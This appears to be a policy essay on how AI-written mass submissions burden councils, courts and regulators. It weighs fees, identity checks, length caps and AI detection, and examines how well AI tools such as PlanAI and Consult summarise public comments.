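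Officials are mostly in the position of the second group. If a council refuses a scheme because of flood risk, nobody finds out whether the new houses would have flooded. Judges learn of some of their mistakes through appeals, but often a year or more later. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, identifies hard-to-verify subjects as the ones where AI could produce masses of plausible but wrong material without being able to help people check it.

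Real decisions also combine many questions. A judge who is right 88% of the time, as people were in the best debate experiment, would get all of ten independent questions right only about 28% of the time. Not every mistake would change the outcome, but an opponent has an incentive to raise more questions if each one is another chance for the judge to be wrong.

The order of speaking may also matter. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier research suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second, but in hearings the sides nearly always speak in turn.

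The biggest difference may be that the laboratory supplies an opponent of equal ability for every argument. Economists' reasons for preferring two advocates to one also depend on both turning up. A tenant who doesn't answer an eviction claim leaves the judge hearing only one side, and a consultation on an obscure rule may attract only the companies the rule would regulate. AI can draft the missing reply, but somebody still has to know about the case and care enough to ask for it.

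## Can fees, identity checks, limits and AI detection keep the volume manageable?

Most of these measures can reduce the number of submissions, but they do less to shorten each one. Those an institution can introduce quickly tend to keep out people with little money or confidence. AI detection can help estimate how much AI text an institution receives, but it is a poor basis for deciding which submissions to reject.

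Governments have done fairly little so far. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit response in 56% of their 84 cases, usually narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. Authorities added friction in 14 cases (17%), brought in AI tools in 21 (25%) and redesigned part of the service in 13 (15%). All the redesigns were small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is genuine.

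Friction appeals to governments because it is quick to introduce. An authority that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once, while a central register or a new set of standard forms can take years and may need a new law. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments to resort to friction when they are unprepared for a surge. They think it would usually work, because it worked in earlier surges, but they did not measure whether it did in their own cases. Their main objection is fairness, since a $50 fee or a weekday appointment hardly matters to a developer's agent but may stop a carer on a low income. They would prefer governments to find out now which services are most exposed, connect those services to digital identity systems and settle which restrictions are legal.

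Barriers that apply to everyone are also poorly targeted if floods of comments are rare. Marcum and Paine's *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) examined 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 federal rulemaking dockets. The yearly average rose from about 279,000 comments in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, mostly because a small number of dockets drew huge organised responses. A general fee would burden people commenting on tens of thousands of quiet dockets to solve a problem in a few.

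### Fees and penalties

In theory, a fee can separate strong claims from weak ones very well. In the hypothetical housing tribunal, AI had cut the cost of preparing a claim to $100, and 400 tenants with weak claims for $5,000 had started to file. Each would win $250 on average, so adding a filing fee of $160 would deter all of them. The 200 tenants with strong claims would still gain by filing. If the tribunal refunded the fee to winners, the average fee paid by a tenant with a strong claim would fall to $64, and the weak claims would still be narrowly deterred.

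This assumes that tenants know their chances and have the money. A tenant whose chatbot has made her overconfident will readily pay the $160, while one with a strong claim but no savings may be unable to. A waiver would help the second tenant, but the fee would no longer deter weak claims from others who also qualify.

The US federal courts already charge $405 to file a civil case, and most of the recent plaintiffs without lawyers did not get the fee waived. The number of these plaintiffs still rose steeply, though it might have risen more without the fee. Some services can't charge a fee. For example, Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid charging people to apply for welfare.

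A flat fee also ignores length, since a company that files 300 pages pays the same as a resident who files one.

The Netherlands introduced a more targeted reform. Companies had been filing objections to property valuations on behalf of owners, and the reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain requests. Owners can still object themselves. The reform could become less effective as chatbots take over the companies' work, and it probably hurts some owners who would not object unless a company did it for them.

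Penalties apply only after something has gone wrong. Fines for unsuccessful applications keep working however good AI becomes, because nobody has to work out who wrote the application. But they also punish honest people whose applications fail. Strong claims at the hypothetical tribunal fail 40% of the time, so 80 of the 200 tenants with strong claims would pay the fine.

It seems fairer to penalise specific misconduct, such as using a false name or citing an invented ruling, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter people. If the authorities caught one in twenty people who invented neighbours, an £85 penalty like the one in the London nightclub case would cost each of them about £4 on average, far less than an honest consultant charges. A penalty also comes only after officials have read the submissions, and a court can't collect much from someone who has no money or lives abroad.

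### Checking who is sending

An identity check stops people from inventing supporters. If it involves contacting the person named, it can also protect people like the Southern Californians who didn't know emails had been sent in their names. It makes a cap on submissions per person enforceable, and it can save honest users some effort by filling in details the government already holds. Schmitz and colleagues report that more than 100 jurisdictions have some kind of digital identity system, but some are much more developed than others.

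Identity checks don't stop a real person from sending a very long AI-written document. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, but its civil courts are still among the more serious cases in the dataset. Filings there have become more complex, and knowing who sent them doesn't make them quicker to read.

Identity checks may exclude people who lack the right documents or a suitable phone. They could also discourage a warehouse worker from commenting on a safety rule if she thinks her employer might see her name. An agency could verify her name without publishing it, but she would have to trust the agency to keep it private. A confirmation link sent by email is less intrusive, but it won't stop a fraudster who controls the email addresses.

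Some websites check only that the sender is human, usually with a puzzle meant to be hard for software. These puzzles no longer reliably distinguish people from machines. Even a perfect one would let through a paid worker who types in a different false name each time.

### Limits on number and length

A cap on submissions per person would have stopped the Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails about one housing scheme, but it would do nothing about 10,000 people who each send one letter. It also needs an identity check, or the same person can submit again under another name. Without exemptions, a cap would shut out a claimant with several genuine benefit disputes, or an adviser who files on behalf of many clients.

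An official's workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes, and a cap controls only the number. *Flow-by-Flow* works out what happens when both grow. Suppose a planning office receives 1,000 letters a year that take ten minutes each, which is 167 hours of reading, and has 250 hours available. If the number of letters grows by 25% a year and the reading time per letter by 15%, the workload grows by 44% a year and exceeds the 250 hours after about 13 months. A cap that froze the number at 1,000 would postpone this to nearly three years. But people who can send only one letter have a reason to put all their arguments into it. If that raised the growth in reading time to 30% a year, the office would run out of hours after about a year and a half, even with the cap.

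A length limit deals with that directly, but without a cap on submissions per person, people can split a long document into parts. Together, the two limit how much of an officer's time any one person can take. An officer reading 240 words a minute needs about four minutes for a 1,000-word letter.

Length limits are hardest on people with complicated evidence. An engineering study of a junction may need forty pages and could be the most useful thing the council receives. The council could limit the argument but not the evidence, though some people would then move their arguments into the appendices. Length limits also disadvantage people who struggle to write briefly. These people used to have no help, but AI is good at shortening text, which makes the limits fairer to them.

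*Flow-by-Flow* proposes replacing fixed limits with a score based on features that a computer can count, such as pages, citations and the number of claims in a patent application. The institution would cap the total load it admits for review. People who exceeded the cap could still have their submissions admitted after a wait tied to their identity. Scoring doesn't require anyone to judge the content, which saves reviewers' time. In simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding capacity, but in most simulations that advantage disappeared if the effect wore off within about six years. These figures depend on assumed growth rates, and the paper presents the scheme as a way to gain time. A score that counts citations would also penalise careful submissions for being well sourced.

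#### A test at a computer science conference

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying several of these measures together. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

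The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026 the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665.

The rules did not keep submissions down to their old level, and a cap of five papers per author wouldn't do so. Suppose 1,600 people wrote 800 papers with three authors each, so that the average person worked on one and a half. If they all went up to five, they could submit about 2,670 papers without any new authors. A cap like this restricts a few very productive people and leaves everyone else room to submit many more.

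The experiment may still have succeeded. There might have been 2,500 submissions without the rules, and nobody can tell from the total how many of the 1,665 papers are good. The video is the most interesting part because it targets understanding rather than volume. Making a video takes little effort for an author who understands the proof and much more for one who doesn't, which is what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted from an ordeal. It is also harder for people who are uncomfortable speaking English, and an author could read out an AI-written script. It would be useful to check whether reviewers who watch the videos reject more papers that turn out to be wrong.

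### Detecting AI text

An institution could instead try to find the AI-written submissions and set them aside. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them written by AI, and uses a detector that catches 96% of AI text. The detector flags 960 of the AI-written comments and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 45 human-written comments if its false positive rate is 0.5%, or 450 if the rate is 5%. These rates are illustrative assumptions. The table adds a second docket in which AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000 comments.

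| AI-written comments | False positive rate | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 960 | 45 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 960 | 450 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 96 | about 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 5% | 96 | 495 | 84% |

The same detector can therefore be right almost every time in one docket and wrong a third of the time in another. An agency can't know in advance which kind of docket it has. If it discards flagged comments, then even in the best row of the table it ignores 45 people who wrote every word themselves, and any one of them could have raised the significant point that gets the rule overturned in court. If it has someone check the flagged comments by hand, as Clarke does at his magazine, it saves no time.

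Detectors are better at estimating the share of comments written with AI than at identifying which ones were. An agency that knows a detector's two error rates can correct the estimate for them. In the second row, the detector flags 1,410 of the 10,000 comments, or 14.1%, which at those error rates corresponds to a true share of 10%. Such estimates are good enough to show whether AI use is growing, and a small error in them doesn't deny anyone a hearing.

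People would also try to beat any detector that mattered. A campaign could run its letters through the same software and reword them until they passed. Clarke keeps his detector's workings secret, but a public body would find that hard, because a person whose comment it rejected would reasonably want to know why. Schneier and Sanders think publications that want only human writing will have to accept work only from authors they trust. A magazine can do that, but a planning authority can't limit objections to residents it already knows.

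### Does it matter who wrote it?

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to review a proposed rule and submits a comment saying that the rule relies on a statute Congress has repealed. Agency staff can check this in a few minutes, and the point is just as good as if a person had found it unaided. If the agency discards the comment because of its AI-detection score, the mistake stays in the rule.

Other comments are valuable only because of the person behind them. A nurse's account of what happened on her ward is evidence because she was there, and would be worthless if a chatbot had made it up. Opinions also count only if someone holds them, whereas data and arguments can be judged on their own. The statute on US rulemaking invites "data, views, or arguments", and the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that people's views and preferences are very often relevant to an agency's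 decision, even though no one thinks rulemaking should be a plebiscite.

An agency that receives a comment from a nurse about her ward needs to know whether she exists, worked there and agrees with what the comment says. Whether she typed it herself matters much less. An AI detector may flag her comment if she dictated notes to a chatbot because English is her second language, but it will pass a letter that a paid worker wrote in the name of an invented neighbour. Even a perfect detector would have passed all of the nearly 18 million fake comments that the FCC received in 2017, because none of them came from generative AI.

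An official can catch invented sources by checking the references directly, whether a chatbot or a person made them up. A flag for AI authorship could help her choose which references to check, since chatbots invent sources, but if she checked only those, she would miss the ones that people invent.

### Rules for American agencies

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, issued a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) describes the agency's advice to use reCAPTCHA (a common test for human visitors) and software that finds duplicates, and to tell the public which kinds of comment would help most. The advice on informing the public has held up best, because AI has since weakened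 both the human test and the search for duplicates.

The Conference also suggested that agencies welcome mass comments filed as one comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. This would save a lot of reading and still put supporters on record. But a campaign gets what it wants only if the public count reflects the signatures, and counting them has proved difficult. Most federal agencies take comments through the website Regulations.gov. Until September 2026, its form asked people who attached a file how many others it represented, and the site added whatever number they typed to the docket's total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test of this on a docket with 310 comments, which showed over a million the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on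 a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was a little over 164,000.

The agency that runs the site fixed the problem by deleting the question, a simple change that shut nobody out. But a joint letter with 10,000 genuine signatures now presumably adds only one to the count, so a campaign that wants a high count again has a reason to send 10,000 separate letters.

Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* welcomed the draft recommendation's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but raised the concern that it still treated genuine mass comments as a disruption. The concern is reasonable, because a rule aimed at fraud can easily end up applying to every large campaign.

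#### H.R. 9643

A 2026 U.S. House bill, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643), would require agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments as far as practicable, and publish a policy on how they handle mass and computer-generated comments. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Clay Higgins, says that automated comments dilute the views of legitimate individuals and give a false sense of public opinion, according to his office.

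The verification rule concerns who submits the comment, not who writes it. Someone who submits a chatbot's text passes, and so does someone who signs a stranger's name, but a disabled person who asks an AI agent to file her own comment might fail. The bill therefore targets bots, a narrower problem than the one Higgins describes.

The bill is more cautious about AI writing. Agencies would not have to label individual comments as computer-generated, and GAO would have two years to report on how common such comments are and how to identify them. The bill also protects consideration of mass comments but has no similar protection for computer-generated ones. An agency might take that omission as permission to give computer-generated comments less weight, though a court would probably still expect the agency to answer a significant point.

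The original version of H.R. 9643 let an agency post one sample of a mass comment and state how many similar ones it had received. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), offered during committee debate, dropped this option. That seems an improvement, because if an agency posts only one letter out of 10,000, the people named on the other 9,999 lose an easy way to discover if someone else used their names.

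The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) announced on 22 July 2026 that the committee had approved the bill. It passed 24–19 on a party-line vote, with Republicans in favor, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later step, and the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The House passed an earlier version in May 2024, but it did not become law.

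The Administrative Conference is also returning to the subject with a new project on how agencies process comments, including how they use AI, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). The Conference asked for the public's views in October 2026, and its members will meet to discuss the results in December 2027 or June 2028, at least five years after the release of ChatGPT.

### Advice addressed to chatbots

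English planning has taken a different approach. Under the PAS guidelines, a chatbot that helps a resident should rely only on verifiable sources, such as national policy and the council's own plan, and flag when it can't confirm a policy or a court case. It should separate fact, interpretation and opinion, and tell users to remove anything they don't understand. It should not help with automated mass submissions. Councils can download the guidelines and add local details.

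The recommended length for a comment on a planning application is 800–1,000 words. If 100 objectors wrote 900 words each instead of 3,000, an officer could read all their letters in about six hours rather than 21. For local plans the recommendation is 400–600 words on each policy, so a resident who commented on every policy in a 50-policy plan could still send 30,000 words.

The guidelines exclude nobody and cost residents nothing, but they are voluntary and work only if a chatbot finds them or a user pastes them in. Someone who wants to overwhelm a council will ignore them. They could still help a good deal if most of the bad letters come from well-meaning people who don't know that the chatbot has made up a policy. A council could test this by linking to the guidelines from a random half of its application pages and comparing the length and accuracy of the objections.

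PAS also wants each letter to end with a note that AI assisted with it. These notes would give councils their first rough count of AI-assisted letters, but only of those whose senders keep the note. Residents will soon learn to delete it if officers read labelled letters less carefully or treat them with the suspicion that the Wiltshire inspector showed.

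## Can AI read the submissions without losing what matters?

AI can sort and summarise thousands of submissions in minutes. In the most informative published trial, its labels matched officials' labels nearly as well as two officials' labels had matched each other in an earlier test. AI is weaker at noticing a point that doesn't fit the pattern, and in the United States a court can strike down a regulation because the agency left one such point unanswered. It is also legally unsettled how much of the reading an agency may hand over to AI.

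### From a pile of letters to a summary

Agencies broke the job of reading submissions into steps long before AI, and software now follows much the same steps. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them into pieces and sort the pieces by category.

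Suppose a labour department receives 10,000 letters about a rule on heat in warehouses. Software first groups the near-copies, so staff read each campaign letter once and still know how many people sent it. A language model then splits every remaining letter into separate claims, since one letter may contain a challenge to the cost estimate, a complaint about a supervisor and temperature records from a loading bay. Next, the model groups claims that make the same point in different words and summarises each group. A good system links each sentence of the summary to the passages behind it, and an official checks the summary against them.

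An error in an early step carries through to the end. If the model files both "the fans cost too much" and "the fans would stop the sprinklers working" under "objections to fans", the summary may leave out the sprinkler problem.

Splitting letters into separate comments can also go wrong. *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle et al., 2024) describes tests for the US Department of Energy in which several models picked out and categorised the comments in letters about environmental reviews. The models closely matched human staff on one short letter. On another, which resembled letters they had handled well, every model returned email headers, contact details and a signature instead of the writer's arguments. Today's models are far better, but the example shows a limit of the links in a summary. An official can use them to catch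 a sentence that misstates a letter, but not to find a letter that the summary left out, because no link leads to it.

### PlanAI's 16 minutes

Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed PlanAI, a language model trained on 15 years of local consultation data. It matches each part of a comment to the policy or chapter it concerns, then summarises the comments by policy, chapter or site. In a 2025 trial, it summarised the responses to three consultations on planning guidance in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026).

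*The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*, by Alex Lord, the Liverpool professor behind the tool, gives a longer time for the manual work. A planning officer needed just over 60 hours to download and process the 320 submissions. Summarising took about 18 of those hours, and PlanAI did it in 16 minutes. The tool cut the summarising time by about 99%, but if the other 42 hours stayed the same, it cut the whole job by about 30%.

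The evidence on quality is weaker. Lord reports that a "qualitative assessment" found no discernible difference between the officer's summaries and PlanAI's, but doesn't say who made the assessment or whether they knew which summaries were which. The officer spent about three and a half minutes summarising each submission, so she may have missed things too. A stricter test would be to list the points in the original letters and count how many each summary kept.

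The government then paid for trials in five more authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG Digital reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but cautions that these savings cover one part of a longer process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable. Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments to process and three months to revise its plan, found that PlanAI had matched some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports also didn't show whether many people or only a few had raised an issue. On a timetable like Greenwich's, three weeks of preparation would take up nearly a quarter of the time, though a second attempt should need less.

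Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summarising in its latest local plan consultation. About 5% did, and officers analysed their responses by hand. The council also showed people a summary of their comment when they submitted it and let them correct the summary. This may be the best check in any of these trials, because people know what they meant and the work is spread over more than a thousand of them. But it covers only the first step, so they can't tell whether their points are still there after the tool condenses hundreds of comments into a page.

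### Consult and the missing themes

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and its AI unit has built a tool called Consult to analyse them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the unit's own test of the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*).

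Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials revise the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each answer. In the trial, six reviewers divided up the answers and corrected the labels. They left the labels on 60% of the answers unchanged. Consult's average F1 score, which falls when it misses a theme or adds a wrong one, was 0.76 out of 1. If a reviewer sees two themes in an answer and Consult finds only one of them, that answer scores 0.67. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other.

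That comparison probably makes Consult look better than it is. The reviewers saw the tool's labels before deciding for themselves, and a busy person may leave a doubtful label unchanged. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer. A fairer test would have them label the answers without seeing the tool's labels.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the disagreements hardly affected the ranking of themes, which they regard as the main influence on policy. Themes moved about one place on average, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes changed places, so a minister who asked for the public's main reason would have heard a different one from Consult than from the reviewers. Consult counted 318 mentions of one theme and 277 of the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

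Consult was worst at recognising reasons that weren't on its list. It labelled such answers "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used that label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, the tool had recorded that the person gave no clear reason. Not all of these were missed points, because reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative answers and sometimes overlooked a theme that was already there. They later decided that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of them. If so, the tool had identified many of these points, and they were lost when the list was shortened.

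The answers in this trial were also short. Even those that took reviewers over a minute averaged only 138 words, so the results are weak evidence of how Consult would handle a 3,000-word objection with an argument buried on its fifth page.

### What American agencies use

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative AI tool that classifies each public comment as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. According to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, the tool's entry in the Department of Health and Human Services inventory, staff chose generative AI because a program trained on comments about one rule may not work on the next. The entry lists documentation of the tool's training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable.

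Sorting comments by stance is poorly suited to a process that doesn't count votes. A hospital that supports a quarantine rule may still point out that one clause is unworkable, and labeling its comment "supports" would hide the objection that the agency has to answer.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* lists an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer", which would categorise comments and combine them into summaries. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the department is using agentic AI, software that carries out several steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, told a conference that complicated rules draw tens of thousands of comments and that staff need to digest them quickly (CDO Magazine).

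EPA says on its website that it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate the arguments in them, sort these by topic and write summaries. People supervise the process and draft the replies. Identifying substantive comments is the riskiest of these uses, because staff are likely to look less closely at whatever the software leaves out. EPA may not be doing much of this yet, since National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that the agency's use of AI appeared to lag behind its plans.

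None of these agencies' descriptions gives an error rate, so an outsider can't compare the tools with Consult.

### Twenty points, each made once

Suppose a docket contains 20 important points, each in a single comment, and an AI reader has a 95% chance of finding each one. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring that below 5%, the agency would need a reader that finds each point about 99.7% of the time.

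Popular points are much safer, because a point made by 500 people will reach the summary even if the tool misses it in half of their submissions. A British department that wants to know what most people think can accept missing a few rare points. But a US agency has to answer a significant comment even if only one group makes it, as the Treasury found with its conservation regulation, so a tool that ranks the main themes well can still be a legal liability.

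Spot checks are unlikely to catch a rare point that the tool misses. If the point appears in only one of 10,000 comments, an official who rereads 500 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies shouldn't use AI for a task if checking the result takes as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check an AI's description of one court case, for example, but would struggle to check its conclusion that a rule is consistent with every relevant case. He thinks it is unclear whether comment review passes this test.

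Ascher suggests trying the tools on old dockets and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking whether the tools catch a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant. This is sensible and would be much better than publishing no error rate, but proving very high reliability takes a lot of testing. A tool would have to find about 1,000 known points in a row before an agency could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of such points.

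A second reading is cheaper. If it also catches 95% of the points, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the chance of missing at least one point falls from 64% to about 5%. But two runs of the same model will tend to make mistakes on the same difficult letters, so a different model, or a person, makes a better second reader.

### Does AI reading count as consideration?

US agency heads have never had to read every comment themselves, because staff and contractors write summaries. But a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, think the same reasoning could apply to an agency that approves an AI summary without any independent effort to review the comments. They had in mind a proposal by DOGE, the Trump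 administration's cost-cutting team, that allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond*, Nachmany imagines EPA pasting every comment into a chatbot and telling it to defend the proposed rule. An official checks the reply for glaring errors and publishes it unchanged. The official record then contains an answer to every major objection, although nobody at the agency has read the objections. Nachmany thinks the best defence of this practice is that a human official approved the text and so adopted its reasoning. He counters this defence by citing the law professor Bridget Dooling, who says that agencies make many of their decisions while drafting, well before anyone signs the rule.

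Dooling's point is a strong argument against letting AI write the replies, but a much weaker one against letting it sort the submissions. Nachmany himself finds it defensible to have AI sort and summarise mass comment campaigns. Most real uses fall between his two cases, and Ascher and Lewis expect litigation, regulation or perhaps legislation to settle which are allowed.

Some critics, including Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, argue that judges won't be able to review a decision if they can't see how the AI reached its output (GovExec). This argument seems stronger for an AI system that chooses a pollution limit than for one that summarises comments. A court can compare a comment with the agency's reply and decide whether the reply is adequate without knowing anything about the software that summarised the comment.

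#### What agencies must reveal

Courts have long required agencies to disclose the important data behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions of any computer model they rely on. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that people could use these duties to ask which AI product an agency used, what instructions staff gave it, what it produced and how they checked the results. He concedes that the duties may not cover every use of AI. He thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes the case for disclosure, and his organisation, Governing for Impact, has submitted such a comment.

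Environmental groups asked EPA for a detailed account of any AI use in its repeal of climate rules, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education in October 2025, saying the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer comments. Skerry (2026) describes the lawsuit in *Don't Believe the Hype*, written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. If agencies use it anyway, the group wants them to disclose it and have people verify the output.

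Congress already requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI tools. These inventories show that the CDC has a tool for comments, but someone whose comment went unanswered also needs to know whether staff used it on her docket.

#### Judges

Judges have less freedom to delegate, because the parties are entitled to the judge's own decision. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 allows the use of AI, but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and urges users to check the AI's output. In England and Wales, official guidance lets judges summarise long documents with AI if they check the result, and advises against using it for legal research. In a 2025 tax case, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the papers for a procedural ruling. He had checked the summaries and did not have to assess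 any witness's honesty.

Less careful use of AI has already contributed to serious errors in court rulings. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew such rulings in 2025 and later explained that an intern in one court and a law clerk in the other had used AI.

A judge who wants help with a 900-page bundle could borrow Greater Cambridge's idea and send the AI summary to both sides for correction before she decides. Each side knows its own case and would notice if its best argument were missing. This would add another round of documents, and the two sides might also argue about the summary itself.

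### Whose submissions an AI reader favours

In the study *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on questions such as tariff policy. Every model's summaries were worse at representing the views that participants believed were minority ones, probably because there were fewer of them and a summary has to leave something out. But a rare opinion about a road scheme could come from the only wheelchair user who uses the crossing.

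AI readers may also favour procedural arguments, which models write far more often than people do. Spangher and colleagues warn that a summary with the same slant would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said", which it already knows. But their benchmark tested what models write, and a model that writes like a lawyer could still summarise a union member's letter fairly.

Some evidence suggests that AI favours AI-written text. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between products, research papers and films using descriptions written by humans or by AI. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. Those models are now old, and choosing a product is quite different from weighing an objection. But in Priest's test on bank complaints, decisions could also depend on which model had reworded the complaint, and in one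 of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the AI judge favoured whoever wrote more. If these biases carry over to public consultations, a resident who writes her own short letter would be at a disadvantage against a neighbour who uses a chatbot.

A system that only groups claims by subject leaves little room for such a preference to affect the results, but one that scores comments for quality, or picks out the "substantive" ones, leaves a good deal.

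People will also tailor their submissions to the software they expect to read them. Job applicants already adjust their CVs for screening software, and Spangher and colleagues note a concern that better style and framing could get more comments past an agency's filters. A company that comments on fifty rules a year can learn what works, which gives it an advantage over someone commenting for the first time. It would help if agencies never hid a comment from human reviewers because of a software score alone.

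Officials can also introduce bias deliberately. DOGE staff had ChatGPT judge, in under 120 characters, whether each humanities grant involved diversity programmes. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told GovExec that the staff could just as easily have told it to ignore every comment that mentioned race. If a manager gave human staff that order, some might object or tell a reporter. Publishing the AI's instructions would restore part of that check.

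### If officials see only the summary

*Ticking the Boxes*, by Harvard law graduate Tara Aida, describes how public comment could become an empty ritual. In it, a housing agency uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, and a person reviews each draft. The public might get longer and more individual replies than ever before, but possibly nobody at the agency read even the best comments to the end, followed them up or discussed them with a colleague. If the commenters also used AI, it would have written both sides of the exchange.

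Aida's main concern is how writing affects the writer. An employee who has to rebut a criticism may discover halfway through that she can't. If AI writes the first draft, she may never find this out, because a chatbot told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will usually produce a response.

Summaries lose detail as well. A nurse's two-page account of a night shift might become "some commenters raised concerns about staffing". That summary is accurate, but it leaves out how the problem arises, which might have led an official to think of a different remedy.

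Tired people skip and misjudge things too. Lord points out that planners are likely to give more weight to the submissions they read most recently. Nachmany quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who complains that agencies pay attention to powerful regular participants and may send other comments to outside contractors "to be ignored". Even the two careful reviewers in the earlier Consult evaluation chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of answers. If a tired official finds 90% of important points, she has an 88% chance of missing at least one out of 20, compared with 64% for the AI reader.

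Aida accepts that officials may be attached to their proposals long before comments arrive, but thinks AI could make this worse. Both sides may be right, because they are comparing different things. AI may well be better at finding the points in a large pile of letters, but officials may need to read and answer those points themselves to change their minds.

If the official and the AI reader each read everything and their misses are unrelated, the chance that they both miss the same point falls to about 10%, but this would save no reading time. A faster arrangement is to let AI handle the repetition and have officials read in full whatever is long, technical or hard to group, along with a random sample of the rest. Officials shouldn't rely on software alone to identify what is hard to group, because Consult so rarely used "Other". Officials would also write the replies themselves.

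The public may not object. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 149 and 250 participants, in which an agency's use of AI to analyse comments did not change people's attitudes. Samples this small could miss a modest effect, and people who accept AI analysis in principle may still object if they learn that software left out their own letter.

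Much depends on how a department uses the hours that AI saves. The Scottish reviewers said Consult left them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy. A department that instead cut staff hours by the same amount would get its summaries just as quickly, but would have fewer people to notice what the summaries left out.

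## Would other ways of taking part work better than open written submission?

Other ways of taking part would work better for some purposes. A council that wants to know how many residents support a road scheme will learn more from surveying a random sample of them than from any number of letters. But when it needs a fact that only a few people know, few methods work better than an open invitation to write in.

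Authorities consult the public to collect facts they lack, to measure support, or to give people a hearing before a decision that affects them. Argument abundance makes useful facts harder to find among plausible but unhelpful points, and it makes the number of submissions a worse guide to how many people care. People who wanted a hearing may find that nobody has time to read their whole submission.

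### Measuring support with a random sample

Suppose a city has 500,000 adults, 40% of whom oppose a new road. Opponents often feel more strongly than supporters, so say 8% of opponents and about 1.3% of supporters write to the council.

| | Oppose | Support | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 200,000 | 300,000 | 40% |
| People who send a letter | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Random sample of 1,000 | about 400 | about 600 | 37–43% in 95% of samples |

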